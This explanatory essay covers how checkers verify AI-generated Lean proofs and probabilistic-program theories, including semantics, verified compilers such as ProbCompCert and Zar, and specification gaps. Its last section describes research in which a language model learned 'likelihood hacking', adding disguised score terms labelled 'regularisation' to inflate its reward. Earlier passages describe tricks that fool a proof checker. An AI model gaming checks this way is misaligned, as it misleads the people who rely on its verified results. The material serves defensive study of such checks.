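Even a perfect kernel can't detect a specification gap, a difference between the formal statement that was checked and what people meant by it. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines + on the natural numbers as multiplication, and the second proves 1 + 0 = 0, which is true under that definition because 1 × 0 = 0. The file compiles, the axiom audit finds nothing wrong, and Lean displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0". Comparator would catch this trick if the reference file used ordinary addition. In a later discussion, Rute (2025) mentions another trick, putting contradictory assumptions before a theorem so that any conclusion follows.

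People also make honest mistakes. Xena gives a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the theorem. An error that makes a statement weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier.

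In OpenAI's October release, the formal statement was often different from the paper's main claim. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a commutative algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but someone who heard only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the kernel had checked a proof of the conjecture.

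OpenAI also claimed more in its December 5 release than Lean checked. The company posted six papers about spaces that have the same topology as the standard four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. The accompanying Lean theorem proves that at least one such space exists, which disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many exist, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that OpenAI's release note explicitly excludes this claim from what Lean checked. The Lean proof also differs from the one in the lead paper, so the kernel's acceptance doesn't confirm the paper's argument.

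The best protection is a short statement that uses definitions people have already examined. Anthropic fixed the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem before Claude began, and later derived Mathlib's version from it. Even if Claude had used strange definitions in the 13 million lines, they could not have weakened that final statement.

During the run, Claude agents also reviewed one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones. One false lemma passed its first review, but a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Trying to prove a false lemma wastes effort, but the kernel would never have accepted a proof of one.

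The intermediate theorems can still mislead people who reuse them. Claude proved results by Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases that the Fermat proof needed, and Anthropic's documentation warns people not to cite them as formalisations of the general theorems.

Some statements are too long to check easily. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding its statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit none of the regular families, and considers the existence of a proof by far the best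 evidence that the statement is right. This is a reasonable argument for a classification, because one wrongly defined group would probably make the list incomplete and the theorem false. The argument would be much weaker for a theorem that a wrong definition could make easier to prove.

Producing this material faster won't help people check it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think a badly run effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. Max and Thomas, who disagree about the bet, agree that mathematicians should be as suspicious of a new formal definition as of a new axiom. They want widely adopted tools that track and limit how many definitions people have to take on trust.

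## What does a theory written as a probabilistic program mean?

A checker can confirm that theory B gives the seed tray a marginal likelihood of 1/1320 only if someone has defined exactly which number those five lines of code stand for. A semantics for a programming language provides this definition by assigning a mathematical object to every program. Running the program isn't enough, since each run produces only one random rate and one weight. The semantics is part of the trusted base, because a checker built on a wrong one would verify the wrong numbers.

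### Sampling, observing and scoring

Theory B uses two operations: sampling, which draws the rate, and observing, which multiplies the run's weight by the probability of each recorded result. For continuous data, observing uses a probability density instead. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) describes a third common operation, scoring, which multiplies the weight by any number the program's author chooses. Scoring is useful to experts but easy to abuse, and banning it doesn't prevent the abuse, because observing can have the same effect. For example, *Probabilistic Programs as Measures* (Staton) points out that observing the value 0 from an exponential distribution with rate r multiplies the weight by r.

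### Measures, densities and kernels

A measure assigns a size to regions, as length does to intervals and area does to shapes. The sizes of separate regions add up to the size of the combined region, even for an infinite sequence of regions. A probability measure gives the whole space size 1. In Staton's dartboard example, the chance of hitting any exact point is zero, yet every dart lands somewhere, so probabilities have to be assigned to regions rather than points.

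A density describes one measure in terms of another, called the base measure. Integrating the density over a region gives the region's size. In another of Staton's examples, someone who has forgotten what day it is notices a 15-minute gap between two buses. Buses arrive at random, at an average of ten an hour on weekdays and three an hour at weekends. With r buses an hour, a gap of t hours has density r·e^(−rt), so the density of a 15-minute gap is 1.42 for a weekend and 0.82 for a weekday. After weighting by the priors, 2/7 and 5/7, the probability that it is the weekend is 41%.

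The value 1.42 can exceed 1 because it is a probability density per hour, not a probability. If we measured time in minutes, both densities would be 60 times smaller and the answer would still be 41%. But if one theory used hours and a rival used minutes, comparing their likelihoods would be meaningless. A checker therefore has to make all theories use the same base measure for the same data.

In probability theory, a kernel is a family of measures, one for each possible input. It is unrelated to a proof kernel, so we call it a "measure kernel" here. `Bernoulli(rate)` is a measure kernel because each rate determines the probabilities of the two outcomes, germinating and not germinating.

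### The seed program, line by line

Theory B as a whole is also a measure kernel, which maps a tray of results to a measure over germination rates. If the first seed in the tray germinated and the second did not, the measure develops as follows.

| Program so far | Density at rate r | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the rate | 1 | 1 |
| Observe the first seed | r | 1/2 |
| Observe the second seed | r(1 − r) | 1/6 |
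| Observe all ten seeds | r⁷(1 − r)³ | 1/1320 |

The total mass is the measure of all rates together, and after the last seed it is the marginal likelihood, 1/1320. Dividing the measure by this total gives the posterior. Rates above 1/2 have a mass of about 1/1489, so the posterior probability that the rate is above 1/2 is about 89%.

The return line determines which outputs the measure covers. If the program ended with `return rate > 1/2`, its measure would put a mass of about 1/1489 on "true" and 1/11,652 on "false", and the total would still be 1/1320.

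There are 1,024 possible trays of ten seeds, and each has its own measure with a total mass. For each count from 0 to 10, the trays with that many germinated seeds have a combined mass of 1/11. The masses for the eleven counts add up to 1, so theory B is normalised. Karwowski and colleagues note that some probabilistic programs, unlike theory B, do not come from a joint distribution over data and outputs, and an AI system rewarded for high likelihoods can exploit those programs.

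### Loops, infinite measures and random functions

A probabilistic program can be treated as an operator that turns one distribution over the computer's memory into another. Dexter Kozen published an early semantics of this kind in 1981, for programs that sample but don't observe, and *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming* (Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen, 2020) explains the approach. The operator for a whole program is built from those for its parts, so a checker can work through a program piece by piece, much as a proof kernel works through a term.

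This approach also gives a meaning to loops. A program that flips a fair coin until it gets heads has no maximum running time, but the chance that it stops after exactly n flips is 2⁻ⁿ. These chances add up to 1, so it stops with probability 1. A program that takes random steps on a three-dimensional grid until it returns to its starting point may never stop. Its output measure totals less than 1, and the difference is the probability that it runs for ever.

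Observing and scoring raise a different problem because they can produce measures with infinite total mass. Staton imagines an astronomer whose instrument becomes more precise the longer it runs, but breaks down after an hour on average. The prior density of a running time of t hours is e⁻ᵗ. If the final reading matches the true distance exactly, its density is eᵗ. The product is 1 for every running time, so the total mass is infinite and there is no posterior. A perfect match has probability zero, so complete programs almost never have this problem, but parts of sensible programs can have infinite mass.

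Some infinite measures make the order of a program's lines matter. The counting measure gives every real number a mass of 1. Suppose a program draws r uniformly between 0 and 1, draws s from the counting measure, and returns whether they are equal. Once r is fixed, exactly one value of s matches it, so "true" gets a mass of 1. If the program draws s first, a uniform r has probability 0 of equaling it, so "true" gets a mass of 0.

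In 2017 Staton proposed interpreting programs as s-finite kernels, which exclude such cases. A measure kernel is finite if a single bound limits its total mass for every input, and s-finite if it is the sum of a sequence of finite kernels. The counting measure on the real numbers isn't s-finite, so no program in Staton's language can define it. Staton proved that feeding one s-finite kernel into another gives an s-finite kernel, and that independent lines can be swapped without changing the result. An AI system and a checker can therefore process the independent lines of a theory in different orders and still agree on its likelihood. In *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels* (2018), Vákár and Ong proved versions of the standard theorems about densities and conditional measures for this class.

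The unknown in a theory may be a function instead of a number. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) gives a short program that draws a random slope and intercept, observes five data points near the resulting line, and returns the line itself, so its output is a probability distribution over functions. Ordinary measure theory has no suitable space for this. Robert Aumann showed in 1961 that applying a function to a number won't be a measurable operation, whichever sets of functions count as measurable.

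Heunen and colleagues avoid the problem with quasi-Borel spaces. A quasi-Borel space is defined by its random variables, which are functions from the real numbers into the space, whereas ordinary probability theory starts with the measurable sets and derives the random variables from them. The random variables must include all constant functions, and changing the source of randomness measurably or gluing pieces of random variables together must give another random variable. A probability measure is a random variable paired with an ordinary distribution on the real numbers, so every integral becomes an integral over the real numbers. The functions between two quasi-Borel spaces form another quasi-Borel space, so a program can return a random function, such as a line.

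*Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) explains that quasi-Borel spaces agree with ordinary probability on standard Borel spaces, which include numbers and lists of numbers, so the answer for seeds stays the same. *Quasi-Measurable Spaces* (2021) generalises quasi-Borel spaces by allowing other sources of randomness and dropping the gluing condition. A small checker could avoid the extra theory by accepting only programs that return numbers. For instance, the line-fitting program could return its slope and intercept. This is harder for theories whose unknown functions have no fixed list of parameters.

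### Missing densities

A program can look reasonable even though one of its distributions has no density with respect to the expected base measure. Staton discusses a well-known puzzle about grades. American grades run from 0 to 4 and Indian grades from 0 to 10. In each country grades are spread evenly, except that the top 1% of students get exactly the maximum. A student is equally likely to come from either country, and we then observe that their grade is exactly 4.

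The student is certainly American, since 1% of Americans get exactly 4 and an Indian student has zero chance of doing so. But a carelessly written program gives only a 72% probability that the student is American, because it combines probabilities with densities. It gives top American students a weight of 1, which is the probability that they get exactly 4. It gives the other Americans a weight of 1/4 and the other Indians 1/10, which are densities per grade point.

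The top students' distribution has no density with respect to length, because it puts all its probability on a single point, which has no length. The remedy is a base measure equal to length plus one unit of mass at 4 and another at 10. Under this measure, the evenly spread grades have density 0 at exactly 4, and the program gives the right answer.

Adding points to the base measure doesn't always give a distribution a density. Dahlqvist and colleagues describe a program that starts at 0 and flips a fair coin before each step to decide whether to add 2/3, then 2/9, then 2/27, and so on forever. Each single result has probability zero, and the set of all possible results has length zero. The resulting Cantor distribution therefore has no density with respect to length, with or without extra points. Karwowski and colleagues fix one base measure for each type of data. A checker that does this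 must also confirm that every observed distribution has a density with respect to that measure, most simply by allowing only distributions from an approved list.

### Events of probability zero

Suppose the gardener has two packets of seeds with unknown germination rates r and s. The rates are independent, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible for each. A botanist then says that the two rates are exactly equal. How likely is it that this shared rate is above 1/2?

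The gardener could take "equal" to mean that the difference r − s is very close to 0, in which case the answer approaches 1/2 as the tolerance shrinks. Or the gardener could take it to mean that the ratio r/s is very close to 1. A tolerance of 1% allows a larger difference between rates near 0.9 than between rates near 0.1, so this version gives more weight to high rates, and the answer approaches 3/4. The answers differ even though both versions approach the same event, r = s. Mathematicians call this the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

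With discrete outcomes, a conditional probability is a ratio of two probabilities, but here the observed value has probability zero, so the ratio would be 0/0. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, explain that Kolmogorov's general definition doesn't fully solve this problem, because it allows conditional probabilities to change on any set of outcomes with probability zero. Without further assumptions, the definition needn't give a definite answer for one particular observed value.

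A checker can avoid the ambiguity by rejecting any theory that conditions on a bare equation between continuous quantities. The theory's author would then have to state how the information arose, for example that the botanist measured the difference with a normally distributed error and recorded 0. That statement is part of the theory's observation model, and the checker can't verify that it is right. *Formal Verification of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs* (Sato, Aguirre and colleagues, 2018) presents a stricter logic for proving facts about programs, which excludes all observations of probability zero.

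### When no algorithm can find the posterior

Some conditional distributions are well defined but cannot be computed. Ackerman and colleagues prove this by constructing a program that is easy to run but whose posterior could be used to solve the halting problem, the task of deciding which computer programs eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve this problem.

Their program first picks a random number N, which selects one machine from a list of all Turing machines. It then produces the binary digits of a number X. Each digit is a fair coin flip, except that if machine N halts at step k, the digit at position k is 1 with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2. Checking whether digit k is biased only requires running machine N for k steps, so anyone can generate X to any accuracy.

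Suppose someone observes X and wants the probability of each N. If machine N never halts, X has density 1. If it does halt, the density is 4/3 or 2/3, depending on the biased digit. Applying Bayes' rule requires averaging these densities over all machines. Ackerman and colleagues chose the prior so that this average, rescaled and written in base 5, has one digit for each machine, which is 3 if the machine never halts and 2 or 4 if it does. Anyone who could compute the average could therefore tell from its digits which machines halt.

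The result rules out a general algorithm for computing posteriors, however slow. It also limits what certificates can establish, even though a checker, like a proof kernel, only has to confirm answers found elsewhere. Ackerman and colleagues show that no program can list all the true lower bounds on these posterior probabilities, or all the true upper bounds. If every true bound had a certificate, a program could find them all by trying every possible certificate in turn. So any sound system of certificates leaves some true bounds without one.

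The posterior becomes computable under fairly mild conditions, provided the distributions involved are themselves computable:

- The data are discrete, and every possible value has positive probability.
- The data have a bounded, computable density given the unknown quantities.
- The data include independent measurement error with a bounded, computable density.

The seed tray meets the condition for discrete data, and the bus example has a bounded, computable density. Many scientific models meet the condition about measurement error, since real instruments are imprecise. But no general method can compute how small the error must be for the answer to come within a chosen distance of the error-free answer.

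Even when a posterior is computable, sampling from it can be slow. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, as cryptographers assume, then a program can easily pick a random string and apply the function to it, but sampling from the posterior for the string given the output is hard.

### What a checker could verify about a program

Some facts about a program follow from simple rules about its text, but others need a proof. For example, no algorithm can always tell whether a program's total mass is zero. Staton gives a program that flips a coin until it gets heads, then observes that a given Turing machine halts after exactly as many steps as there were flips. The total mass is above zero only if the machine halts.

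Bounds are often easier to prove than exact values. *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs* (Batz, Katoen and colleagues, 2025) considers a program that picks a random point in a square and tests whether it lies inside a quarter circle. The exact probability is π/4, or about 0.785. By dividing the square into a 16-by-16 grid, the paper proves an upper bound of 0.85 without solving the integral. For programs with loops, it shows that a computer can eventually refute any false upper bound of this kind, but no algorithm can confirm every true one.

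A checker could make the following judgments about a theory, given suitable proofs:

| Judgment | Theory B and the gardener's tray | What the checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| The program is well formed | The rate given to `Bernoulli` is always between 0 and 1 | Typing rules |
| Every observed distribution has a density against the agreed base measure | Each seed has two outcomes, and the base measure counts each once | A list of approved distributions, or a proof |
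| The program is normalised | The masses of all 1,024 trays add up to 1 | Restrictions on the language, or a proof |
| The total mass for the actual data is neither zero nor infinite | It is 1/1320 | A proof, since no algorithm works for every program |
| The marginal likelihood has a stated value or lies within stated bounds | It equals 1/1320 | A derivation of the integral, or of bounds on it |
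| Two programs have the same meaning | Observing the seeds in reverse order changes nothing | A proof that uses rules such as reordering |
| A posterior probability lies within stated bounds | The probability that the rate is above 1/2 is between 0.88 and 0.89 | Bounds on the mass above 1/2 and on the total mass |

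## What has been machine-checked about probabilistic programs and inference?

A gardener could trust the figure of 1/1320 either because a checker had checked a derivation of that number or because someone had proved, once, that the software that computes such numbers is correct. Researchers have mostly taken the second approach. They have verified compilers and samplers for small languages, each covering some of the steps from a program to a posterior probability. Others have formalised the probability theory that both approaches need.

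### From programs to densities

*A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions* (Eberl, Hölzl and Nipkow, 2017) describes a compiler, verified in Isabelle, that turns a probabilistic program into a formula for its density. The paper's test program draws x uniformly between 0 and 1, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability x. It returns x + 1 after heads and x after tails. The compiler's output simplifies to a density of 1 − z for results z between 0 and 1, and z − 1 for results between 1 and 2.

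The theorem guarantees that whenever the compiler returns a formula, that formula is the program's density and is never negative. For some programs no rule applies, and the compiler returns nothing rather than a wrong formula.

The formula may contain unsolved integrals. Given a program that draws a germination rate r and then simulates two seeds, the compiler would express the probability that the first sprouts and the second doesn't as an integral of r(1 − r), and someone would still have to work out that it equals 1/6. The language has only five built-in distributions, including the normal and the Poisson. It has no lists or recursion, and it treats real numbers as exact. Users still have to trust Isabelle, the definitions of the two languages, and the code generator that turns the verified compiler into an ordinary program.

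The project took about three months and 10,000 lines of Isabelle, a third of them for general measure theory and other supporting results.

### A verified part of Stan

Scientists in many fields use Stan, a probabilistic programming language. In Stan, the core of theory B looks like this:

```
parameters {
  real<lower=0, upper=1> rate;
}
model {
  rate ~ uniform(0, 1);
  for (i in 1:10)
    seeds[i] ~ bernoulli(rate);
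}
```

For each `~` line, Stan adds the logarithm of a density to a running total, although the line looks like a random draw. At a rate of 0.7, the total after ten seeds is −6.11, the logarithm of 1/450.

Stan then estimates the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which takes random steps among possible rates. In a simple version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the sampler proposes a new rate and always accepts it if the density is higher. A move from 0.7 to 0.5 lowers the density from 1/450 to 1/1024, so the sampler accepts it with probability 450/1024, or about 0.44. In the long run, the share of time the sampler spends in any range of rates approaches the posterior probability of that range.

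Bugs in probabilistic programming software are hard to notice, because a strange answer may only mean that the sampler needs more steps. Stan versions 2.10 to 2.13 had a bug that slightly biased the estimates for almost every program, and nobody noticed for more than six months. Tassarotti and Tristan (2023), in *Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language*, describe this bug and present ProbCompCert, a compiler for a subset of Stan. They verified three of its steps in Rocq.

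One step replaces each `~` line with an explicit addition to the total. Another removes the limits on parameters, so the sampler can propose any real number x. The program then converts x to a rate of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The conversion stretches some ranges of rates more than others, so the compiler must add a correction to the total. Without it, the program would compute the chance that the gardener's eleventh seed germinates as 0.70 instead of 0.67.

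The remaining step drops constants. The sampler only compares densities, so a factor that applies equally to every parameter value cancels out. Leaving out the factor of 1/√(2π) in the normal density, for example, saves work. But if a `~` line with a normal distribution runs only when the rate is above 1/2, dropping the constant gives those rates 2.5 times too much weight. ProbCompCert keeps the constant in such cases, but Stan drops it from every `~` line. Stan's developers had written in the manual that this did not affect the sampling, but they accepted Tassarotti and Tristan's counterexamples.

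### The ProbCompCert theorem in detail

For a given program and data set, let Z be the integral of the density over all parameter values. Let L be a set of ranges, one for each parameter, and let U(L) be the integral of the density over the values inside those ranges. The posterior probability that the parameters lie in L is U(L)/Z. For theory B, L might be the rates between 1/2 and 1.

Tassarotti and Tristan proved that each of the three steps leaves U(L)/Z unchanged for every L. The theorem relies on several assumptions.

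The data must be "safe", meaning that the model finishes running, without an undefined operation, for every allowed parameter value. A program isn't safe if it tries to read a tenth seed from a list of nine, or if it loops forever for even one allowed value of the rate. If the data aren't safe, the theorem guarantees nothing about what the compiled program does. A cautious user would therefore need to prove safety separately for each program and data set.

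Z must exist and be nonzero, which no algorithm can confirm for every program. Each parameter's lower limit must be below its upper limit, and the mathematical library must compute what its definitions state.

The proof also treats floating-point numbers, the limited-precision numbers that computers use, as exact real numbers. Tassarotti and Tristan added axioms under which any real number can be converted to a floating-point number and back without changing. These axioms are false because there are infinitely many real numbers but only finitely many floating-point numbers of a given size. Someone could use them to prove any statement, as with the constant `cheat` in the earlier example.

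Tassarotti and Tristan acknowledge that the axioms are false. They keep them in a separate module and think no one is likely to exploit the contradiction by accident. That is reasonable when the people writing the proofs are honest. A checker that accepts proofs from an untrusted AI system would have to forbid these axioms, so it could not use the theorem until someone proved a version that allows for rounding.

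Even with exact arithmetic, the theorem would guarantee the correct posterior but not the correct marginal likelihood, Z. Dropping constants changes U(L) and Z by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. With ten normally distributed measurements, the compiled program's Z can be about 9,800 times too large. This error doesn't affect estimates within one theory, but it would badly distort a comparison with a rival theory. Eberl and colleagues' compiler keeps the constants.

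The theorem covers about 530 lines of compiler code and needed about 9,800 lines of proofs and definitions. Stan's parser, the program that proposes new parameter values and the Metropolis–Hastings loop are unverified. ProbCompCert passes its output to CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, but nobody had formally connected the two proofs by 2023.

### Verified samplers

Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee (2022), in *Formally Verified Samplers from Probabilistic Programs with Loops and Conditioning*, went further and verified the sampling itself. Their compiler, Zar, turns a discrete program into a sampler that uses only fair coin flips. For example, to return "true" with probability 2/3, a sampler can flip a coin and return "true" if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the sampler flips again, returning "false" on tails and starting over on heads. The probability of "true" is then 1/2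 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3.

Bagnall and colleagues proved in Rocq that if the coin flips are uniformly distributed, the share of Zar's samples with any given property converges to that property's exact posterior probability. The program may contain unbounded loops, as long as it stops with probability 1 and has some chance of satisfying its observations. Zar requires rational probabilities and doesn't support continuous distributions, so theory B would need a rounded rate, such as a whole percentage.

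In practice, the coin flips come from a pseudorandom number generator. A generator with finite memory eventually repeats itself, so it can't exactly satisfy the theorem's definition of uniformly distributed flips. The generator is therefore in the trusted base, along with Rocq, the definition of a correct sample, the tool that translates Rocq code into OCaml, the OCaml compiler, and a short driver program.

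The theorem also places no limit on running time. Zar handles observations by running the program and discarding any run that contradicts the data. With the rounded version of theory B, about one run in 1,300 would reproduce the gardener's ten seeds in order. For a tray in which 70 of 100 seeds germinated, the figure would be about one in 3 × 10²⁷, so the sampler would still be correct but far too slow to use.

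A list of samples from Zar is not a certificate either, because a sceptic has to rerun the sampler, as with Pollack's proofs that rely on random choices.

SampCert, a Lean library, contains verified samplers for the discrete Laplace and discrete Gaussian distributions. Organisations add noise from these distributions to the statistics they publish to protect the privacy of the people in the data. The samplers draw from known distributions and do no Bayesian inference.

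### Formalised probability theory

Eberl and colleagues had to prove a general rule for integration by substitution themselves, and their first proof took almost 1,000 lines. Proof assistants now have much larger probability libraries. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) describes Lean's treatment of Markov kernels, which are measure kernels whose measures all have total mass 1. Mathlib also has the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which builds a probability measure on infinite sequences from kernels that describe each next step. An MCMC run is such a sequence, so a Lean proof about MCMC could start from this theorem.

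Affeldt, Cohen and Saito formalised s-finite kernels in Rocq to handle programs that also observe data. *Experimenting with an Intrinsically-Typed Probabilistic Programming Language in Coq* (2023) presents a formalised language with sampling, scoring and normalisation, whose syntax can express only well-typed programs. People can use the language to reason about simple programs.

Two other results would help a checker handle problems that arise from the semantics of probabilistic programs. *Measure Construction by Extension in Dependent Type Theory with Application to Integration* (2022) cites a Rocq formalisation of the Radon–Nikodým theorem, which gives conditions under which one measure has a density with respect to another. Hirata, Minamide and Sato formalised quasi-Borel spaces in Isabelle to model programs that return random functions.

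These libraries may be more useful than a verified compiler for checking theories from an untrusted source, even though they don't run inference. If theory B were written as a measure kernel in Lean, Lean's own kernel could check a proof of the 1/1320 without sampling or floating-point numbers. The gardener would only have to trust Lean and the definitions in the statement.

### Program logics for expected values

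A program logic is a set of rules for proving facts about programs from their text. Many logics for probabilistic programs use weakest pre-expectations. The weakest pre-expectation of a quantity that depends on how the program ends is the expected final value of that quantity, given the program's starting state.

Under theory A, a program for two seeds takes two lines:

```
{ a := 1 } [1/2] { a := 0 }
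{ b := 1 } [1/2] { b := 0 }
```

Each line chooses between its two assignments with probability 1/2, and 1 means that the seed germinates. To find the probability that at least one does, we start with a quantity that is 1 if a + b ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise, and work backwards:

| Point in the program | Expected final value |
|---|---|
| After both lines | 1 if a + b ≥ 1, otherwise 0 |
| Before the second line | 1 if a = 1, otherwise 1/2 |
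| Before the first line | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 |

Each line needs only substitution and a weighted average, so a small checker could follow the calculation.

Loops are harder to verify. *Automated Verification of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs via a Dependent Refinement Type System* (Kura and Unno, 2024) shows how a standard rule for recursive programs can fail. Suppose a program flips a fair coin until it gets heads and counts the tails. If we count only the first flip, the expected number of tails is 1/2. For the first two flips it is 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. Every figure is below 1, so the rule would accept the claim that the full program's expected count is below 1, when it is exactly 1. The paper's tool is therefore restricted to claims that remain true in the limit, such as "at most 1". It solved 11 of 14 benchmark problems, and mostly proves upper bounds because exact values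 and lower bounds are harder.

Caesar is a verifier based on weakest pre-expectations. Schröer, Haase and Katoen (2025), in *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing*, use it on a network that sends each packet by one of two routes, with equal probability. One route loses no packets and the other loses 0.05%. Caesar can confirm that at least 99% of packets arrive. An extension to Caesar finds that the proof doesn't need the equal split, since each route alone delivers at least 99%.

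Schröer and colleagues call this kind of simplified program a certificate, but a proof kernel could not check it. Caesar turns the claim into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, which searches for a solution or a contradiction. Users have to trust both Caesar's translation and the solver.

Caesar isn't well suited to large data sets either. Batz and colleagues, who extended it to continuous uniform distributions, expect programs with thousands of observations to be too large for current SMT methods. Users must also supply an invariant for each loop, a formula that bounds the expected result no matter how many passes remain.

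### Verifying inference algorithms

Much of the work on inference algorithms uses paper proofs or specialised type checkers. In *Compositional Inference Metaprogramming with Convergence Guarantees*, Handa, Mansinghka and Rinard (2019) studied systems that apply different MCMC methods to different parts of a problem. They proved that the combination converges to the posterior if each method does and the way of choosing parts meets two conditions: any sequence of changes can be undone, and the choices together let the sampler reach every region with positive probability. As with Zar, the guarantee holds only in the limit.

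Sato and colleagues use their logic to prove that the average of n independent samples differs from the true mean by ε or more with probability at most σ²/(nε²), where σ² is the variance of one sample. By this bound, about 20,000 independent samples from theory B's posterior would be enough to estimate the probability that the rate is above 1/2 to within one percentage point, with at least 95% confidence. MCMC samples are not independent, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly.

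*Verifying Handcoded Probabilistic Inference Procedures* (Atkinson, Yang and Carbin, 2018) presents Shuffle, a language for writing inference code by hand, including Metropolis–Hastings. Its type checker enforces the rules of probability. For instance, a programmer can multiply the density of A given B by the density of B to get the joint density of A and B. In one example, the code relies on earthquakes being independent of burglaries. Shuffle doesn't verify assumptions like this, but it records them in a log for people to audit, much as Lean's axiom audit lists the axioms behind a theorem.

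Sequential Monte Carlo carries many weighted samples through a program and copies the most promising ones. Ścibior and colleagues proved it correct on paper. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, called a guide, to the posterior. Bagnall and colleagues mention a type system that guarantees a guide is compatible with its model. This rules out some programming errors, but a compatible guide can still fit the posterior poorly.

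### From these theorems to a working system

| Result | Tool | Programs covered | What the proof establishes | What it leaves to trust or assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eberl and colleagues' compiler | Isabelle | Small language without lists or recursion | The output is the program's density | Exact real numbers, code generator, solving the integrals |
| ProbCompCert | Rocq | Subset of Stan | Three compiler steps preserve the posterior | Exact floating-point arithmetic, parser, sampler |
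| Zar | Rocq | Discrete programs with loops | Samples converge to the posterior | Random bits, translation to OCaml, enough running time |
| SampCert | Lean | Two noise distributions | The samplers have the right distributions | Random bits, execution outside Lean |
| s-finite kernels | Rocq | Programs that sample and score | General theorems about what programs mean | A separate proof for each program |
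| Quasi-Borel spaces | Isabelle | Programs with random functions | General theorems about what programs mean | A separate proof for each program |
| Markov kernels | Lean | General probability theory | Theorems about kernels and conditioning | A separate proof for each program |
| Caesar | SMT solver | Mainly discrete programs | Bounds on expected values | Translation, solver, users' loop invariants |

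Floating-point arithmetic can give wrong values even for simple likelihoods. Under theory A, a sequence of 1,100 seeds has probability (1/2)¹¹⁰⁰, which is too small for a 64-bit floating-point number and rounds to zero. Using logarithms avoids this but introduces small rounding errors at each step. When all the probabilities are fractions, a checker can use exact arithmetic instead. Normal densities involve e and π, so a checker would have to compute upper and lower bounds on their values.

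Tassarotti and Tristan considered tracking rounding errors through the compiler and sampler. They found earlier theoretical work on how rounding affects MCMC, but that work doesn't cover the changes Stan's compiler makes to a program.

Practical samplers are also more complicated than the verified ones. Stan's standard sampler uses the slope of the log density to propose distant moves that are still likely to succeed. ProbCompCert adds a random normal step to each parameter, which is much less efficient. Verifying Stan's method would require proofs about the code that calculates the slopes and the simulated motion that uses them. ProbCompCert's language would also need nested arrays, operations on whole vectors, and more kinds of parameter limits.

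Writing proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. Eberl and colleagues needed three months for 10,000 lines, while the Claude agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem averaged that many lines of Lean every 12 minutes. AI systems could plausibly fill many of these gaps, although machine-written proofs may be longer than they need to be. People would still have to read the definitions. ProbCompCert's semantics is 1,060 lines long, and a mistake there could mean that a valid proof is about a language that isn't quite Stan.

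## Can a checker stop a program from inflating its own likelihood?

Suppose an AI system adds the line `score(10000)` to theory B. The program describes the seeds exactly as before, but the marginal likelihood it gives the gardener's tray rises from 1/1320 to about 7.6, and theory B now beats theory A by about 7,800 to 1. A checker that verified only the arithmetic would accept this, because the program's total mass really is about 7.6.

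If a program multiplies its likelihood by 10,000, a checker can catch it with ten seeds, because the reported "probability" is 7.6 and no probability can exceed 1. With a hundred seeds, the correct likelihood is so small that the inflated value is still far below 1. With continuous data, even correct densities can exceed 1, so a value above 1 doesn't prove inflation. A checker therefore has to examine the likelihoods of all possible data sets, including those nobody observed.

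Karwowski and colleagues call this kind of cheating likelihood hacking. If Z(y) is the marginal likelihood that a program gives to data set y, then the program hacks its likelihood when

M = Σ Z(y) ≠ 1,

where the sum covers every possible data set and becomes an integral for continuous data. For theory B, M is 1. With the extra line, it is 10,000.

### Four programs

Karwowski and colleagues trained a language model to write programs in PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic programming. Their paper includes four of these programs. Each models three yes-or-no observations, so anyone can add up the likelihoods of all eight possible data sets.

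One program is honest. It has the same structure as theory B, and its total is 1.

Another program draws a probability p and then adds −10 log(|p − 0.5| + 10⁻⁶) to the log score, in a line labelled "regularisation". The added term is always at least 6.9 and reaches 138 at p = 0.5, so it multiplies the likelihood of every data set by at least about 1,000. The label makes the line look legitimate, because regularisation is a standard way to discourage extreme parameter values.

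A third type of program observes the same data twice, under two different distributions, and also adds a score term. In one such program, which earned the highest reward available, the second observation used a uniform density. That density equals 1 at both possible values, so it left the likelihood unchanged, and all of the inflation came from the score term.

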